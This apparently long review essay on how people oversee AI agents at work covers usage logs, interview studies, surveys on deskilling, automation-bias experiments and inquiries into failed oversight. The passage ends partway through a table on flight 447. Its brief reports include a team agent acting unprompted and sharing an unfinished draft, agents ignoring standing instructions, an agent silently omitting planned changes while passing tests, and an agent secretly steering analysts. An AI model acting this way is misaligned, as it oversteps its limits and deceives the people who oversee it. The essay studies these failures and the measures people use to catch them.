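Logs record how well people work with the agent. They don't show whether people understood what they approved or what they could do without the agent. The Finnish accounting firm's usage records would have looked excellent for years before it withdrew its software. Some of Anthropic's staff worry about losing the skills they need to write and criticise code, and a rising success rate could easily hide such a loss.

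Usage logs also don't record who chose the level of automation. Garner Health made auto mode the default for all 550 of its employees and encourages them to spend about two hours a week automating the most repetitive parts of their jobs. Its records would look like those of 550 people who had each come to trust the agent. Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026), which draws on interviews with people at 58 companies, found that some automation comes from the top down. Quick approvals look the same in a log whether the employee is trying to meet a target or is confident that the work is right.

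The June study covers only interactive sessions, in which a person gives instructions as the work proceeds, so it leaves out the most automated work. Anthropic says that non-interactive use makes up a substantial share of activity. This use includes agents that start on a schedule or on a signal from other software, possibly with nobody present. The study's estimate that people make 70 per cent of planning decisions therefore doesn't apply to the stage where human control is most in doubt.

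## Interviews and surveys about control at work

Researchers can fill some of the gaps in usage logs by asking people about their work. But people can report only what they have noticed, and the Finnish accountants hadn't noticed that they were losing their skills. Interviews and surveys are therefore good evidence of how people feel about working with AI and how they respond to it, but weaker evidence of how much control they have.

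### An agent in the team chat

In *Working with Agentic 'Teammates'*, Qadri, Denton and colleagues (2026) studied Team Agent, which Google placed in the chats and documents of more than 20 of its own teams for five months. The agent had its own account, so teams could share files with it as they would with a colleague. It reported software bugs, arranged meetings and summarised discussions, sometimes without being asked. The researchers interviewed 17 people from 11 teams in June and July 2026 and found their opinions sharply divided. One person called the agent a "lifesaver". Another had posted a design document that got lost in a busy chat, and a month later the agent found it for a team leader, who approved the document.

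In other episodes, the agent caused problems. In one team, it compared documents, mistook newer versions for contradictions and left many comments asking for corrections. Developers spent much of the next morning dealing with the notifications. In another team, it tagged a vice-president in 16 bugs, though an executive wouldn't be the one to fix them. While a third team was chatting about a poster that one member was still working on, the agent posted a link to the draft, which its author hadn't wanted anyone to see yet.

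The agent had access to the files and tools it used in these episodes, but it had no information about the unwritten rules for using them. Access settings can't easily show that a poster in the shared folder isn't ready. A readable list of rules would have helped only if somebody had thought to include that. The mistakes were also awkward to clear up, because ordinary office software has no simple way to find and undo everything an agent has done.

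The agent could also weaken colleagues' checks on each other. One participant described asking for help in the chat and getting a response only from the agent. Colleagues saw the response and assumed that someone was dealing with the problem, so none of them helped. In an invoice team, a clerk who asked "does this bank account look odd to anyone?" could get an answer from the agent and never hear from the one colleague who would have recognised the account.

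### Independence that the agent has to earn

Several participants compared the agent to a new employee. A junior colleague gets easy tasks at first and more freedom after doing them well, whereas Team Agent could act on its own initiative from the beginning. "It hasn't earned its space, it has asserted its space," one participant said. Some teams added these stages themselves. One kept the agent to internal chats, where its mistakes would be easy to correct. Qadri and colleagues recommend that designers have an agent start with tight limits, which a team can loosen as the agent proves dependable.

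This is staged automation with the team deciding when to take the next step. It is a sensible idea, but comparing the agent to a junior employee can mislead. A person who handles easy tasks well for months is probably ready for slightly harder ones. Participants noticed that the agent could be excellent at finding bugs and hopeless at judging a social situation, a combination they rarely saw in people. It would be safer to grant an agent independence separately for each kind of action. If an invoice agent has paid 5,000 electricity bills correctly, that is very little evidence that it can handle changed bank accounts. The team also has to keep checking the agent's work during the trial period, or it will end up trusting the agent because of work that nobody examined.

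Participants also cared about who had decided to adopt the agent. Those who felt they had a say were patient with its faults and curious about it. One who felt it had been "thrust upon us" resented almost everything it did unprompted. Yet every team member had signed a consent form before the agent arrived. Another participant didn't remember anyone agreeing to let the agent send them private messages, although the system was designed to message only people who had agreed. Signing a form gives people little say if the team has already decided, and they can't use a setting that nobody has explained to them. Qadri and colleagues conclude that teams, not senior managers, should decide whether to adopt such agents. This may be right, but people who came to like the agent may also remember having more say than they did.

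Team Agent's developers co-wrote the paper. The researchers who ran the interviews joined after the agent was in use, and they chose the participants and did the analysis themselves. The developers saw only the findings and anonymous quotations, and reviewed the finished paper. The paper reports many embarrassing episodes, which suggests that the developers didn't suppress much. A bigger limitation is that all the participants worked for one technology company, and eight of the 17 had used the agent for a month or less. The researchers also relied on what people told them and didn't observe the teams at work.

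### How developers oversee their agents

For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 software developers in July and August 2025 about how they supervise programming agents. Twelve of the developers worked at Microsoft, where the researchers also work. The developers described four forms of oversight.

| Form of oversight | What developers did | What made it difficult |
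|---|---|---|
| Setting limits in advance | Listed things the agent must never delete, or wrote standing instructions for a project | Agents sometimes ignored instructions, and some developers kept the default settings |
| Planning together | Agreed a plan with the agent, split the work into small pieces or wrote the crucial lines themselves | They couldn't tell in advance how much detail the agent needed |
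| Watching | Glanced at the agent's log and stopped it if it seemed stuck | Its explanations could be confident and wrong |
| Reviewing afterwards | Read the changes, ran tests or asked another AI to check | They had to understand a lot of code they hadn't written, and check it again after every fix |

Experiments with permission prompts test only whether people catch a bad action when it appears. The developers also set goals and rules before the agent did anything. Someone who would miss a dangerous command at the fiftieth prompt can still forbid that kind of command in advance. But not every developer could do this. One used an agent that another team had set up, and didn't know how it was configured.

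Developers rarely watched agents work. Dhanorkar and colleagues suspect this was because they gave agents small tasks, which finished so quickly that developers could wait for the result. Watching also achieved little when it revealed a problem. One developer found that an agent rarely recovered after a correction in the middle of a task, so it was better to stop it, rewrite the instructions and start again. Waiting for the result worked well enough in mid-2025, but it lets far more go wrong on a task that takes an agent several hours. People are also bad at watching a quiet screen for that long. Splitting long tasks into stages with a review after each would preserve the developers' method, but the reviews would take up some of the time the agent saves.

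### Four shortcuts in review

Reviewing finished work took so much effort that developers found ways to do less of it. Some treated the agent's plan as a faithful account of what it had done. One said he looked at the plan and the result and didn't care what happened in between. But in the Waypoint trial, an agent left out some of the changes it had planned, and its program still passed the researchers' tests.

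Developers also took passing tests as proof that the code was correct. One argued that if people took full responsibility for the tests, they could treat the code as a black box. This would give people real control, because whoever writes the tests decides what counts as success. But it depends on the tests covering everything that matters, and the defects that Dissanayake and colleagues planted had all passed the supplied tests.

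A third shortcut was to skim the code, the agent's reasoning or its summary of changes for anything odd. Finally, developers trusted the agent when working with something unfamiliar. One released a feature in Go, a programming language he hadn't known a month earlier. He said he had reviewed every line and that they "looked legit", but admitted he wasn't qualified to judge Go code. Another gave the same task to two agents and felt safer when they agreed, although two agents can easily make the same mistake.

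Dhanorkar and colleagues regard these shortcuts as necessary adaptations to systems that produce more than anyone can read. The shortcuts are reasonable for a prototype that will be thrown away, but they can all fail at once. If the plan for an invoice program omits refunds, tests based on that plan will omit them too, and someone skimming the code will see nothing wrong. Trusting the agent with unfamiliar work is riskier still, because the person checks least there and is also least likely to notice an error.

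The study doesn't show how many errors the shortcuts let through. Most of its participants were experienced programmers, 13 of them with at least seven years of experience. Less experienced programmers would probably need the shortcuts more and be worse at knowing when to distrust them.

### From doing the work to supervising it

The same change in people's work appears well beyond software. *Humans in the Loop* (Armstrong and Shah, 2026) reports on an MIT project's interviews with people at more than 20 companies, most of them large, between 2023 and 2025. At first the companies tried almost everything. Employees and managers at one insurer proposed more than 300 uses for generative AI in 2023, and the company adopted about 30. After about a year, finance chiefs wanted evidence that the tools were worth the money. The uses that survived tended to solve a problem the company already had and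 to combine AI with other software and a human reviewer.

Employees in these companies increasingly moved from doing a task to supervising it. At Mass General Brigham, a hospital network, a tool drafted replies to patients' messages for doctors and nurses to edit. Another insurer's field staff used to search manuals before judging a property's risks, and the insurer wanted them to check an AI's summary instead. These supervisors have formal authority over the result, but whether they also have real authority depends on what they know about the patient or the property beyond what the AI shows them.

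Supervisory jobs vary widely. Nuclear plant operators have interesting, well-paid work, while people who mind machines in factories often earn less and are harder to recruit. Armstrong and Shah see a similar range emerging with AI, from tedious checking of generated text to skilled troubleshooting. They found no consistent evidence that AI raised or lowered the skill jobs require, and conclude that employers have considerable freedom to decide which happens.

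One technology company used that freedom to keep control over what it told customers. Its AI sorted each question into a category, and an ordinary program then sent a fixed reply for that category. The company chose this design because it couldn't predict what the AI would write. The AI can still put a question in the wrong category, but it can't invent a promise about refunds. Other companies had less choice, because vendors added AI features to software the companies already used and so took the next step in automation for them.

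These findings come largely from managers, who may describe an employee's work as "supervision" when the employee experiences it as clicking "approve" all day. Companies also tended to test new tools with enthusiasts, whose experience may not be typical. Google partly funded the research.

What a company calls its AI may affect how people supervise it. MIT IDE's *Adding AI to the Org Chart* describes a survey of 1,261 human resources and finance managers, in which 31 per cent said they already present AI as a teammate or employee, and 23 per cent said their company lists AI agents on its organisation or work charts. According to PYMNTS's *The AI Hire Doesn’t Answer to Anyone*, related research found that managers who reviewed documents from an "AI employee" were 44 per cent more likely to pass them on for further review instead of checking them themselves. Further review can help, but if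 each reviewer expects the next one to check the document, it may pass through several people without anyone reading it. In one company, people said that "Kevin", an AI system, had made a mistake, as if the system could be held responsible.

### Software that supervises people

Sometimes the system supervises the employee. Team Agent privately messaged people about their tone, once after misreading a sarcastic joke as serious. One participant felt they had to be "super positive all the time" to avoid these messages. Another compared the agent to Big Brother. Some people moved sensitive conversations, such as those about hiring, to chats without it. Yet Qadri and colleagues point out that the agent gathered data in much the same way as the email and chat software participants used every day. Participants seem to have objected to the agent taking part in their conversations and judging them.

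This fits a 2024 paper that Qadri and colleagues cite. In it, Rachel Schlund and Emily Zitek found that people feel less autonomy and resist more when an algorithm monitors them than when a person does.

Monitoring can also be hard to notice. A retailer in the MIT study gave shop staff an AI assistant for questions about products and stock. Staff also asked it personal questions that revealed their insecurities and tensions in their teams. Armstrong and Shah describe this as a way for workers to tell managers things they might never have said otherwise. Employees who thought no person would learn what they had asked would be less pleased to discover that managers could.

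Google's staff could remove their agent from a chat or tell it to stop, but a courier whose app assigns and times each delivery usually can't do either. The unease at Google is therefore a poor guide to how such workers feel, and it isn't evidence of whether they can challenge a decision or change the rules behind it.

### How much involvement workers want

Between January and May 2025, Shao, Zope and colleagues surveyed 1,500 US workers in 104 occupations about what they want from AI (*Future of Work with AI Agents*, 2025). The workers and 52 AI experts rated the same 844 tasks that people do on computers.

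Part of the survey used the Human Agency Scale. At its lowest level, H1, the AI does the task alone. At H2 it needs a little human input to do its best. At H3 the person and the AI are equal partners and do better together than either would alone. At H4 the AI needs human input to succeed, and at H5 it can't function without continuous human involvement.

H3 was the most common choice in 47 of the 104 occupations. Workers chose a higher level than the experts for 47.5 per cent of tasks, the same level for 26.9 per cent, and a lower level for about a quarter. Shao and colleagues conclude that workers generally want more human agency than the technology requires. The researchers expect friction as AI improves.

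The wording of the question makes this conclusion less certain. The question was how much collaboration "would be needed to complete this task effectively", which concerns what the task requires. A bookkeeper might answer H4 because they want to keep the decision, or because they think the AI would get it wrong. In the second case, they could be happy to hand the task over once the AI improved. The experts also agreed only moderately, scoring about 0.51 on a measure where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Their ratings describe the AI of early 2025, so the gap today could be quite different.

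In a separate question, workers rated how much they wanted AI to do each task for them if it could do it completely. They leaned towards automation for 46.1 per cent of tasks, most often to free time for more valuable work. They were less keen on automating tasks they enjoyed or tasks whose automation they feared would cost them their jobs. Only 17.1 per cent of tasks in arts, design and media got a favourable rating, and people there often wanted help with organising their work but not with the creative part. This helps explain why other studies found both enthusiasm and resistance, since the same person may welcome automation of paperwork but oppose it for design work.

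Workers' desire for automation was only weakly related to what the experts thought AI could do, with a correlation of 0.17, where 0 would mean no relationship. It did not match actual use either. The ten occupations whose workers most wanted automation accounted for only 1.26 per cent of the use of Anthropic's chatbot in an earlier set of records. Heavy use in an occupation is therefore weak evidence that its workers want to hand over their tasks.

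### Fear of losing skills

Wolters Kluwer's *Clinicians and patients are calling for greater oversight in healthcare AI use* reports that 70 per cent of US nurses are concerned about deskilling, compared with the 77 per cent of doctors mentioned earlier. The polling firm Ipsos questioned 152 nurses and 203 doctors in March 2026, according to a Wolters Kluwer press release. The samples are small enough that the difference between the two professions could be due to chance, but the worry is widespread in both.

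It is less clear whose skills the clinicians are worried about. Lenharo describes them as afraid of losing their own, but respondents could have had their colleagues in mind. Fierce Healthcare's *Wolters Kluwer Health survey examines AI use and concerns among clinicians, patients* reports that the survey defined deskilling broadly, as over-reliance on AI that reduces skills and the ability to spot poor recommendations. In the same survey, 73 per cent felt at least somewhat confident that they could judge an AI's answer without consulting an outside source. Since 74 per cent of all the clinicians were concerned about deskilling, at least 47 per cent must have been both concerned about it and confident in their own judgement. They may expect to lose the skill later, or expect other people to lose it.

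Despite this worry, the share of doctors who use AI several times a day rose from 10 per cent in 2025 to 38 per cent in 2026. Only 27 per cent of clinicians knew of any published AI policy at their workplace, and 22 per cent of those, or about 6 per cent of all the clinicians, said that it set out the responsibilities of clinicians and AI tools. If so few know who should catch an AI's mistakes, employers can hardly assume that somebody will catch them.

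Other surveys give very different figures. In an American Medical Association survey, 88 per cent of doctors had at least mild concerns about skill loss, according to eMarketer's *81% of doctors report AI use, but ‘deskilling’ is a top concern*. Another survey, summarised by Diagnostic Imaging, found that only 39 per cent of respondents were concerned about over-reliance and skill loss. A survey that counts mild concern will find more concern, so a single percentage is weak evidence. Wolters Kluwer sells reference tools that clinicians use to check medical information, so it has an interest in publicising doubts about AI.

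In the American Medical Association's survey, 70 per cent of doctors were also very or somewhat concerned about the skills of today's medical students and trainees. Senior doctors are well placed to notice if trainees struggle with things that earlier trainees could do. But older professionals have often doubted the skills of younger ones, and only tests like those in colonoscopy can show whether these doctors are right.

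### Feeling in control and being in control

The most optimistic survey is the one Microsoft ran with 20,000 workers in ten countries for its 2026 Work Trend Index. According to *Microsoft's New Work Data Has a Surprise* (Milanesi, 2026), workers gain control over decisions as AI takes over more of the execution. Workers may well feel this, and some may be right, but people can feel in control when they are not. The analysts whom Anthropic's agent secretly steered often felt that the result was their own, and would probably have said in a survey that they were in charge. The rising comfort of people who used DoubleAgents may likewise not reflect actual control.

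People can also underestimate their control. The Google employee who objected to private messages from Team Agent could have asked to be removed from its contact list, but apparently didn't know the list existed.

An invented example from the invoice company shows how much the control people feel they have can differ from the control they actually have. Suppose 20 fraudulent invoices arrive in a year, each with a changed bank account. The company tries three arrangements and asks its clerk each time to rate how much control they feel they have.

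| Arrangement | Feeling of control, out of 7 | Frauds stopped, out of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| The clerk approves all 200 payments a day | 6 | 2 |
| The system pays routine invoices and holds changed bank accounts until the clerk has phoned the supplier | 3 | 18 |
| The clerk can see every payment on a dashboard and has an hour to stop it | 6 | 4 |

In the first arrangement, no payment goes out without the clerk, who feels important but reads almost nothing. In the second, thousands of payments go out without the clerk's approval, and the clerk feels sidelined but stops nine times as many frauds as in the first. The dashboard makes the clerk feel important again, because the clerk can look at anything, but most frauds get through while the clerk is looking at something else. A company that used a staff survey to choose between these arrangements would pick the first or the dashboard, which are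 both bad at stopping fraud.

The clerk's low rating in the second arrangement is partly right, though, because the clerk can no longer question ordinary payments and gets less practice at matching invoices to orders. The clerk has more power to stop fraud but less over everyday decisions, and a single question about "control" mixes the two together. Researchers would learn more by asking the clerk which rule they last managed to change, which payment they last stopped and whether they could do today's work by hand. The company can check the first two answers against its records and test the third.

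## Trials of measures to keep people attentive and practised

A clerk who misses most frauds might catch more if the company changed when the clerk sees the AI's answer, how often errors turn up, or how much work the clerk still does by hand. Researchers have tested some of these changes, but most of the experiments lasted an hour or less. They show whether a measure works at first, but not whether it still works once people are used to it.

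### Deciding before the AI answers

People who see an AI's answer first may never form a view of their own. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) recruited 199 people online to test three ways to prevent this. Participants looked at pictures of meals, picked the ingredient highest in carbohydrates and chose a substitute for it. A simulated AI identified that ingredient correctly 75 per cent of the time. Some people saw its suggestion and an explanation immediately. Others had to choose first and could then change their answer, wait 30 seconds for the suggestion, or click a button to see it.

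| Correct ingredient chosen | No AI | Suggestion shown at once | Decide first, wait or click |
|---|---|---|---|
| On all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| When the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |

The three designs more than tripled the share of correct choices when the AI was wrong, but people using them still did much worse on those questions than people without AI. The designs did not differ significantly from one another, so the experiment gives no reason to prefer having people decide first over a simple delay.

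Accuracy over all questions hardly changed. Since the AI was wrong on a quarter of them, the figures imply that people who had to decide first, wait or click did slightly worse when it was right (about 67 per cent correct, compared with 72). This gap may be due to chance. If it is real, these designs lower total accuracy when the AI is wrong less than about a fifth of the time, and a company would use them only where the AI's errors do far more harm than its correct answers do good.

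People also gave the worst ratings to the designs that best protected them from errors, so a company that lets staff choose how the AI presents its answers will probably end up with a design that does little to stop them. The benefit was larger for people who enjoy demanding thinking. The study took about 15 minutes.

### Newer tests with language models

Having people decide before they see the AI's answer has done less well in later trials. In *From Tool to Teammate*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025) had 70 US doctors diagnose written cases with a system based on GPT-4. Doctors who recorded their own answers before seeing the AI's scored 82 per cent on average, and those who had the AI from the start scored 85 per cent, but this difference could be due to chance. On the final diagnosis and next steps, the doctors who had the AI from the start did significantly better, by 8.9 per cent.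 Deciding first also took about a minute longer per case, though this could be due to chance too. The AI alone scored at least as well as either group, so the trial provides little evidence about what happens when the AI is wrong.

A flaw in the trial's design was that the AI received the doctors' answers together with the case. The transcripts suggest that those answers influenced its analysis, despite instructions to work independently. A company that wants independent opinions from a person and an AI has to withhold each one's answer from the other until both have answered.

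Asking people to think before they use AI suits work where they have time to think. In *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints*, Zhi, Kumar and Lee (2026) asked 393 people to read a set of conflicting documents and write an essay defending a decision. With 10 minutes, people who had a chatbot only in the first third of the time scored 3.8 on average, and those who had it only in the last third scored 1.9. With 30 minutes, the order reversed, to 4.5 and 5.8, although this second gap was not statistically significant on its own. An invoice clerk with half a minute per payment is also short of time, so telling the clerk to think first would probably lead to worse decisions.

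Another idea is to make people answer questions about an AI's plan before they accept it. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) tested this with 214 people in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, planting an error in three of five writing tasks. People who had to identify the plan's assumptions accepted fewer flawed results than people who had to answer "what if" questions about changing a step. But neither group differed significantly from people who answered no questions, and the assumptions group ranked lowest on accuracy in an analysis that adjusted for differences between participants. Participants thought the "what if" questions were more helpful. The questions may have no effect, and users' opinions are evidently a poor guide to which ones to keep.

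Warnings look more promising. For *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) gave 72 doctors six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT, three of which contained serious errors. Doctors scored 7.6 percentage points higher (confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9) if they also saw the chatbot's general accuracy and a traffic light for each case, based on ratings from three other AI models. The light directs attention to the doubtful cases without slowing down the others. However, real systems are rarely wrong half the time, and doctors may take less notice of a light that is nearly always green. If all the models make the same mistake, a green light will make the doctor more confident in it.

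### Planting errors in the stream of work

Even attentive people miss more errors when errors are rare. Airports try to counter this with software that inserts a picture of a gun or bomb into the X-ray image of a passenger's bag. The screener learns afterwards that it was a test. Many countries require such systems. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) reports that at many airports under EU rules, a screener who catches too few of these fake threats must retrain and pass a test before returning to work.

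Screeners at one airport caught 88 per cent of the false threats, but this doesn't show that planting false threats helps people find real ones. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, tested that with students who searched for rare letters among similar ones. In one experiment, the students found 68.0 per cent of the real targets normally and 75.6 per cent when the researchers mixed in extra displays with planted targets. False alarms did not increase.

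To achieve this gain, the students had to search 50 extra displays for every 150 real ones. When every planted target was a T, they got no better at finding an O. Eye tracking showed that they looked first at items resembling the target the researchers planted most often. A company whose only planted errors are changed bank accounts should therefore not expect its clerks to notice more duplicate invoices. The experiments compared short blocks of work, so they do not show whether the gain lasts for months.

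Becker and colleagues concluded that planted targets help by making people expect more targets, and that feedback alone doesn't explain the benefit. Feedback is still useful, because in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) it helped people adjust to whether a language model had been right or wrong. People who received none were as easily persuaded by a model that had been wrong four times in a row as by one that had been right four times. A clerk who misses a planted fraud should therefore hear about it at once.

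### What 50 planted errors can show

The company can also use planted errors to measure how well people check, because it knows the right answers. If reviewers catch *k* of *n* planted errors, their estimated catch rate is *k*/*n*. The table gives 95 per cent confidence intervals calculated with Wilson's method, which works better than the usual margin of error for small samples.

| Planted errors caught | Estimated catch rate | 95% confidence interval |
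|---|---|---|
| 7 of 50 | 14% | 7% to 26% |
| 30 of 50 | 60% | 46% to 72% |
| 44 of 50 | 88% | 76% to 94% |
| 176 of 200 | 88% | 83% to 92% |

Fifty plants are enough to distinguish a team that reads invoices from one that clicks through them, but too few to detect a moderate decline, since a fall from 44 caught to 38 could easily be chance. Estimates for individuals are even less certain. If five clerks share the 50 plants equally, each sees 10, and a clerk who catches 9 could have a true catch rate anywhere from 60 to 98 per cent.

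For the invoice team, 50 planted invoices a month would be about one in 80, and reviewing them would take 25 minutes at the usual speed. The company would have to make sure it never paid a planted invoice.

The catch rate means little without the false-alarm rate. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checked an AI's assessments of teaching videos. They caught 44 per cent of the planted errors but also objected to 10 per cent of the correct assessments. Random objections at that rate would have caught 10 per cent of the errors, so only the remaining 34 percentage points are evidence of real checking.

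The planted test items also have to look real. Professional screeners judged that 34 per cent of the airport images contained visible flaws or showed an implausible scene, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. People who learn to recognise the fakes will score well on the test without getting better at detecting real threats.

The result also depends on where the company plants the errors. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) proposes measuring the share of planted flaws that get past both the AI monitors and the human reviewers. Suppose an automated check sends 70 per cent of frauds to a clerk, who catches 90 per cent of those. The company stops 63 per cent of all frauds, but if it planted errors only in the clerk's queue, it would report 90 per cent. The difference could be large at Anthropic, where staff review about 50 records of agents' work a week. The paper estimates that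 this is less than 0.01 per cent of agent activity.

### Regular work without the system

Attentive people still can't check an invoice if they no longer know what a correct one looks like. Aviation has the longest experience of trying to preserve such knowledge through practice. In 2013 the FAA, citing an increase in handling errors, encouraged airlines to include manual flying in normal flights as well as in training. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (Gan and Gan, 2026) reports that an official audit three years later found the FAA had no process to ensure that pilots stayed proficient at manual flying. The FAA was also poorly placed to find out how often they flew by hand, so it could hardly tell whether its advice had changed anything.

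The best evidence that practice helps comes from a study of 126 randomly selected airline pilots, also described by Gan and Gan. Recent practice was a better predictor of how precisely the pilots flew a manual approach than total experience was. However, pilots who fly well by hand may also choose to do it more often.

US nuclear regulators require practice rather than just advising it. A reactor operator must work at least seven 8-hour or five 12-hour shifts each quarter to keep an active licence. An operator who falls short must complete 40 hours under supervision. Operators also take a test every year. A company could copy this combination of required practice and testing, because the test would show whether the practice was enough.

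Proposals in other fields are mostly untested. *AI as Teammate* (2026), on medical training, argues that the remedy for a lost skill is, in principle, simply to bring back the practice that AI displaced. *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck* (2026) recommends alternating between work with and without AI. For accountants, two of the researchers who studied the Finnish firm that withdrew its software suggest training without automation, workshops on unusual cases, and audits in which staff must justify an output. They made these suggestions to Athow (2025), in *Researchers warn that skill erosion caused by AI could have a devastating…*, and reported no trial of them.

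The staff time these measures take is easier to estimate than their benefit. Suppose a clerk in the invoice team needs six minutes to process an invoice by hand and half a minute to review one processed by the AI.

| Arrangement | Hours a month for 4,000 invoices |
|---|---|
| All by hand | 400 |
| All through the AI | 33 |
| 10 per cent by hand, the rest through the AI | 70 |

Practice takes 37 hours a month, about a quarter of a full-time job. This doubles the team's remaining work, but the company still keeps nine-tenths of the time the AI saves.

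Whether 10 per cent is enough depends on how fast people forget. In the simple model of skill described earlier, even workers who forget slowly keep only about a third of full skill with this much practice. The company could get more from the same hours by choosing the 400 invoices at random and showing clerks the AI's answer only afterwards. If the AI is wrong on one invoice in 100, this would also reveal about four of its errors a month.

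### Fewer decisions and second reviewers

Instead of spending 100 minutes a day clicking through 200 invoices, the clerk could spend ten minutes on each of ten doubtful payments, which is long enough to phone the supplier. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) similarly recommends limiting reviewers' workload so that they have time to deliberate. The evidence for this approach is mostly indirect. For example, Claude Code's users reject a much larger share of plans than of permission prompts. The approach also works only if the system picks the right ten payments.

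*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that people can't reliably catch agents' errors by reviewing finished work, and calls for supervision while the agent is running. That is a good reason not to leave all review until the end. But a company can also have a person make a large decision early, by having someone approve the plan or by making the agent stop when no rule covers a case, as DoubleAgents does.

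Rotating reviewers might limit fatigue, but it would leave most of the problem unsolved. In Anthropic's experiment, testers refused only about 17 per cent of dangerous commands even early in a session.

Pairing reviewers can help more, but less than it would if each caught errors independently of the other. Two independent reviewers who each catch 60 per cent of errors will together catch 84 per cent. Suppose instead that half of the errors are obvious and both reviewers always catch them, while each has a 20 per cent chance of catching any of the others. Each still catches 60 per cent on average, but the pair catches only 68 per cent. Experiments on visual search have had mixed results on whether a second reader reduces misses of rare targets, and Becker and colleagues warn that the cost may be prohibitive. A company should probably reserve pairs for the few decisions that could do serious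 damage.

### The case against these measures

All of these measures take time, and a competitor that skips them will have lower costs until something goes wrong. Gan and Gan use a model to show why a sensible company might stop paying for practice as its automated checker improves. In one illustration, people with the best checker detect 99.3 per cent of errors while it works but 21.5 per cent when it first fails, because the company no longer keeps them in practice. With the weakest checker, the figures are 86.8 and 75.0 per cent. Ensuring that people could always detect at least half of the errors would raise costs by about 15 per cent for the company with the best checker. These numbers come from assumptions, but they show that skills can decline without carelessness.

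People also evade measures that slow them down. In Everett and colleagues' trial, 6 of the 43 doctors who were supposed to decide first didn't always follow the procedure, even though a researcher was running the session. Some pasted in the case without their own answers. *Data Governance* also recommends requiring a written reason whenever a reviewer agrees with the AI, but a busy reviewer could ask the AI to write it. Planted errors are harder to evade because they measure what people catch, as long as people can't tell which errors are planted.

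The most basic objection is that the skills may not be worth maintaining. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) points out that people with AI are often more capable than people without it, and that the field evidence that AI weakens their unaided skills is thin. Few companies would gain by making staff practise long division. This is a good reason to choose carefully which skills to maintain, but it doesn't show that companies can let every skill lapse.

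### Which skills to keep

In *When Not to Automate*, Rodríguez Arias, Chouliaras and de la Chica (2026), of the bank Santander's AI lab, propose a formal way to decide whether to automate a role fully. Their protocol first checks whether automation would bring a net benefit of at least 15 per cent. It then scores four risks from 0 to 1: loss of unwritten knowledge, loss of resilience, exposure to regulation and loss of trust. A score of 0.70 or more on any risk rules out full automation. So does a weighted average of 0.60 or more, which catches roles with several moderate risks.

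In the examples, the protocol recommends automating invoice entry, which has an average risk of 0.10, and keeping people in charge of sorting technical incidents, which scores 0.82 on resilience. Nobody has yet shown that these recommendations lead to better outcomes. The examples are stylised, the lab's own experts chose the weights, and a study of past automation decisions has not produced results. The protocol also gives invoice entry a score of zero for unwritten knowledge. Esko Penttinen, one of the researchers Athow interviewed, argues that people often gain insight into a business from such tedious details. If he is right, a company that follows the protocol could automate the work that trains its future fraud investigators.

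A simpler test has three questions. How often will people have to correct the system or work without it? Would they have time to relearn the skill or bring in help before they had to act? Does anyone have to answer for the result? A company can let a skill lapse if help would arrive before serious harm and nobody needs the skill to vouch for the work. If help would come too late, practice is worth paying for when it costs less than the losses it prevents. Anyone who must vouch for the work needs enough skill to judge it, even if the system rarely fails.

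| Skill in an accounts department | How often people need it | Time to act | Who answers for it | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typing invoices into a form | In an outage every few years | Days | Nobody in particular | Let it go |
| Matching invoices to orders | In an outage every few years | Days | The finance manager | Keep a few people in practice |
| Recognising a fraudulent change of bank account | Several times a year | An hour | The clerk on watch and the finance manager | Train everyone on watch and plant errors |
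| Calculating tax on fixed assets | Whenever the software changes | Weeks | The accountant who signs | Keep at least two people in practice |

Suppose a clerk's time costs €40 an hour. Doing 10 per cent of the invoices by hand then costs about €17,600 a year. If the system fails once every five years, practised clerks must prevent at least €88,000 of losses per failure to justify the expense. A large fraud could cost that much, though a week of late payments might not.

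The estimate of how often the system will fail is the weakest part of this calculation. It should include more than breakdowns, since managers at the Finnish firm decided to withdraw software that was working well.

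## Inquiries into failed oversight and the legal duty to provide it

A company can decide how much practice and checking to pay for, unless the law requires it to keep people in control. Laws on automation often do this by making somebody responsible for oversight. Two official inquiries show what can happen when the people responsible lack the means to step in. One examined the 2009 crash of Air France flight 447, and the other examined Robodebt, an Australian government scheme that unlawfully demanded money from people who had received welfare payments.

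Neither case involved modern AI. The aircraft had a conventional autopilot, and Robodebt followed fixed rules. Like case studies, inquiries that study only failures can't show how often oversight fails. Their great advantage is access to evidence. French investigators recovered the flight recorders from the bottom of the Atlantic, and Australia's government had to produce over 958,000 documents, according to Tasmanian Times' *Report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* (2023).

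### How the crew of flight 447 lost control

The Airbus A330 was flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris at night with 228 people on board. France's air accident investigators reconstructed its last minutes in BEA's *Final Report on the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012):

- **2:02.** The captain left the cockpit to rest. He had implied that the less experienced of the two copilots was in charge, but never said so in front of both.
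- **2:10:05.** Ice crystals had probably blocked the probes that measure airspeed. The readings disagreed, and the autopilot switched itself off. The less experienced copilot took the controls and raised the nose much too sharply for that altitude.
- **2:10:51.** A stall warning began and sounded for 54 seconds. In a stall, the wings meet the air at too steep an angle to hold the aircraft up, so the pilot has to lower the nose. The copilot kept raising it.
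- **2:11:42.** The captain came back. By then the aircraft was falling at about 10,000 feet a minute.
- **2:14:28.** The aircraft hit the sea, and everyone on board died.

About a minute after the autopilot switched off, all three airspeed displays briefly showed the same speed again. The original fault had cleared, but the pilots never realised that the aircraft was stalling.

### Lack of practice or confusing displays

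The BEA found problems with both the pilots' training and the information in front of them.

| Stage of the emergency | What the copilots had not practised | What the cockpit presented |
|---|---|---|
| Taking over | Flying by hand at high altitude | No message that the airspeeds disagreed, although the computers had detected it |
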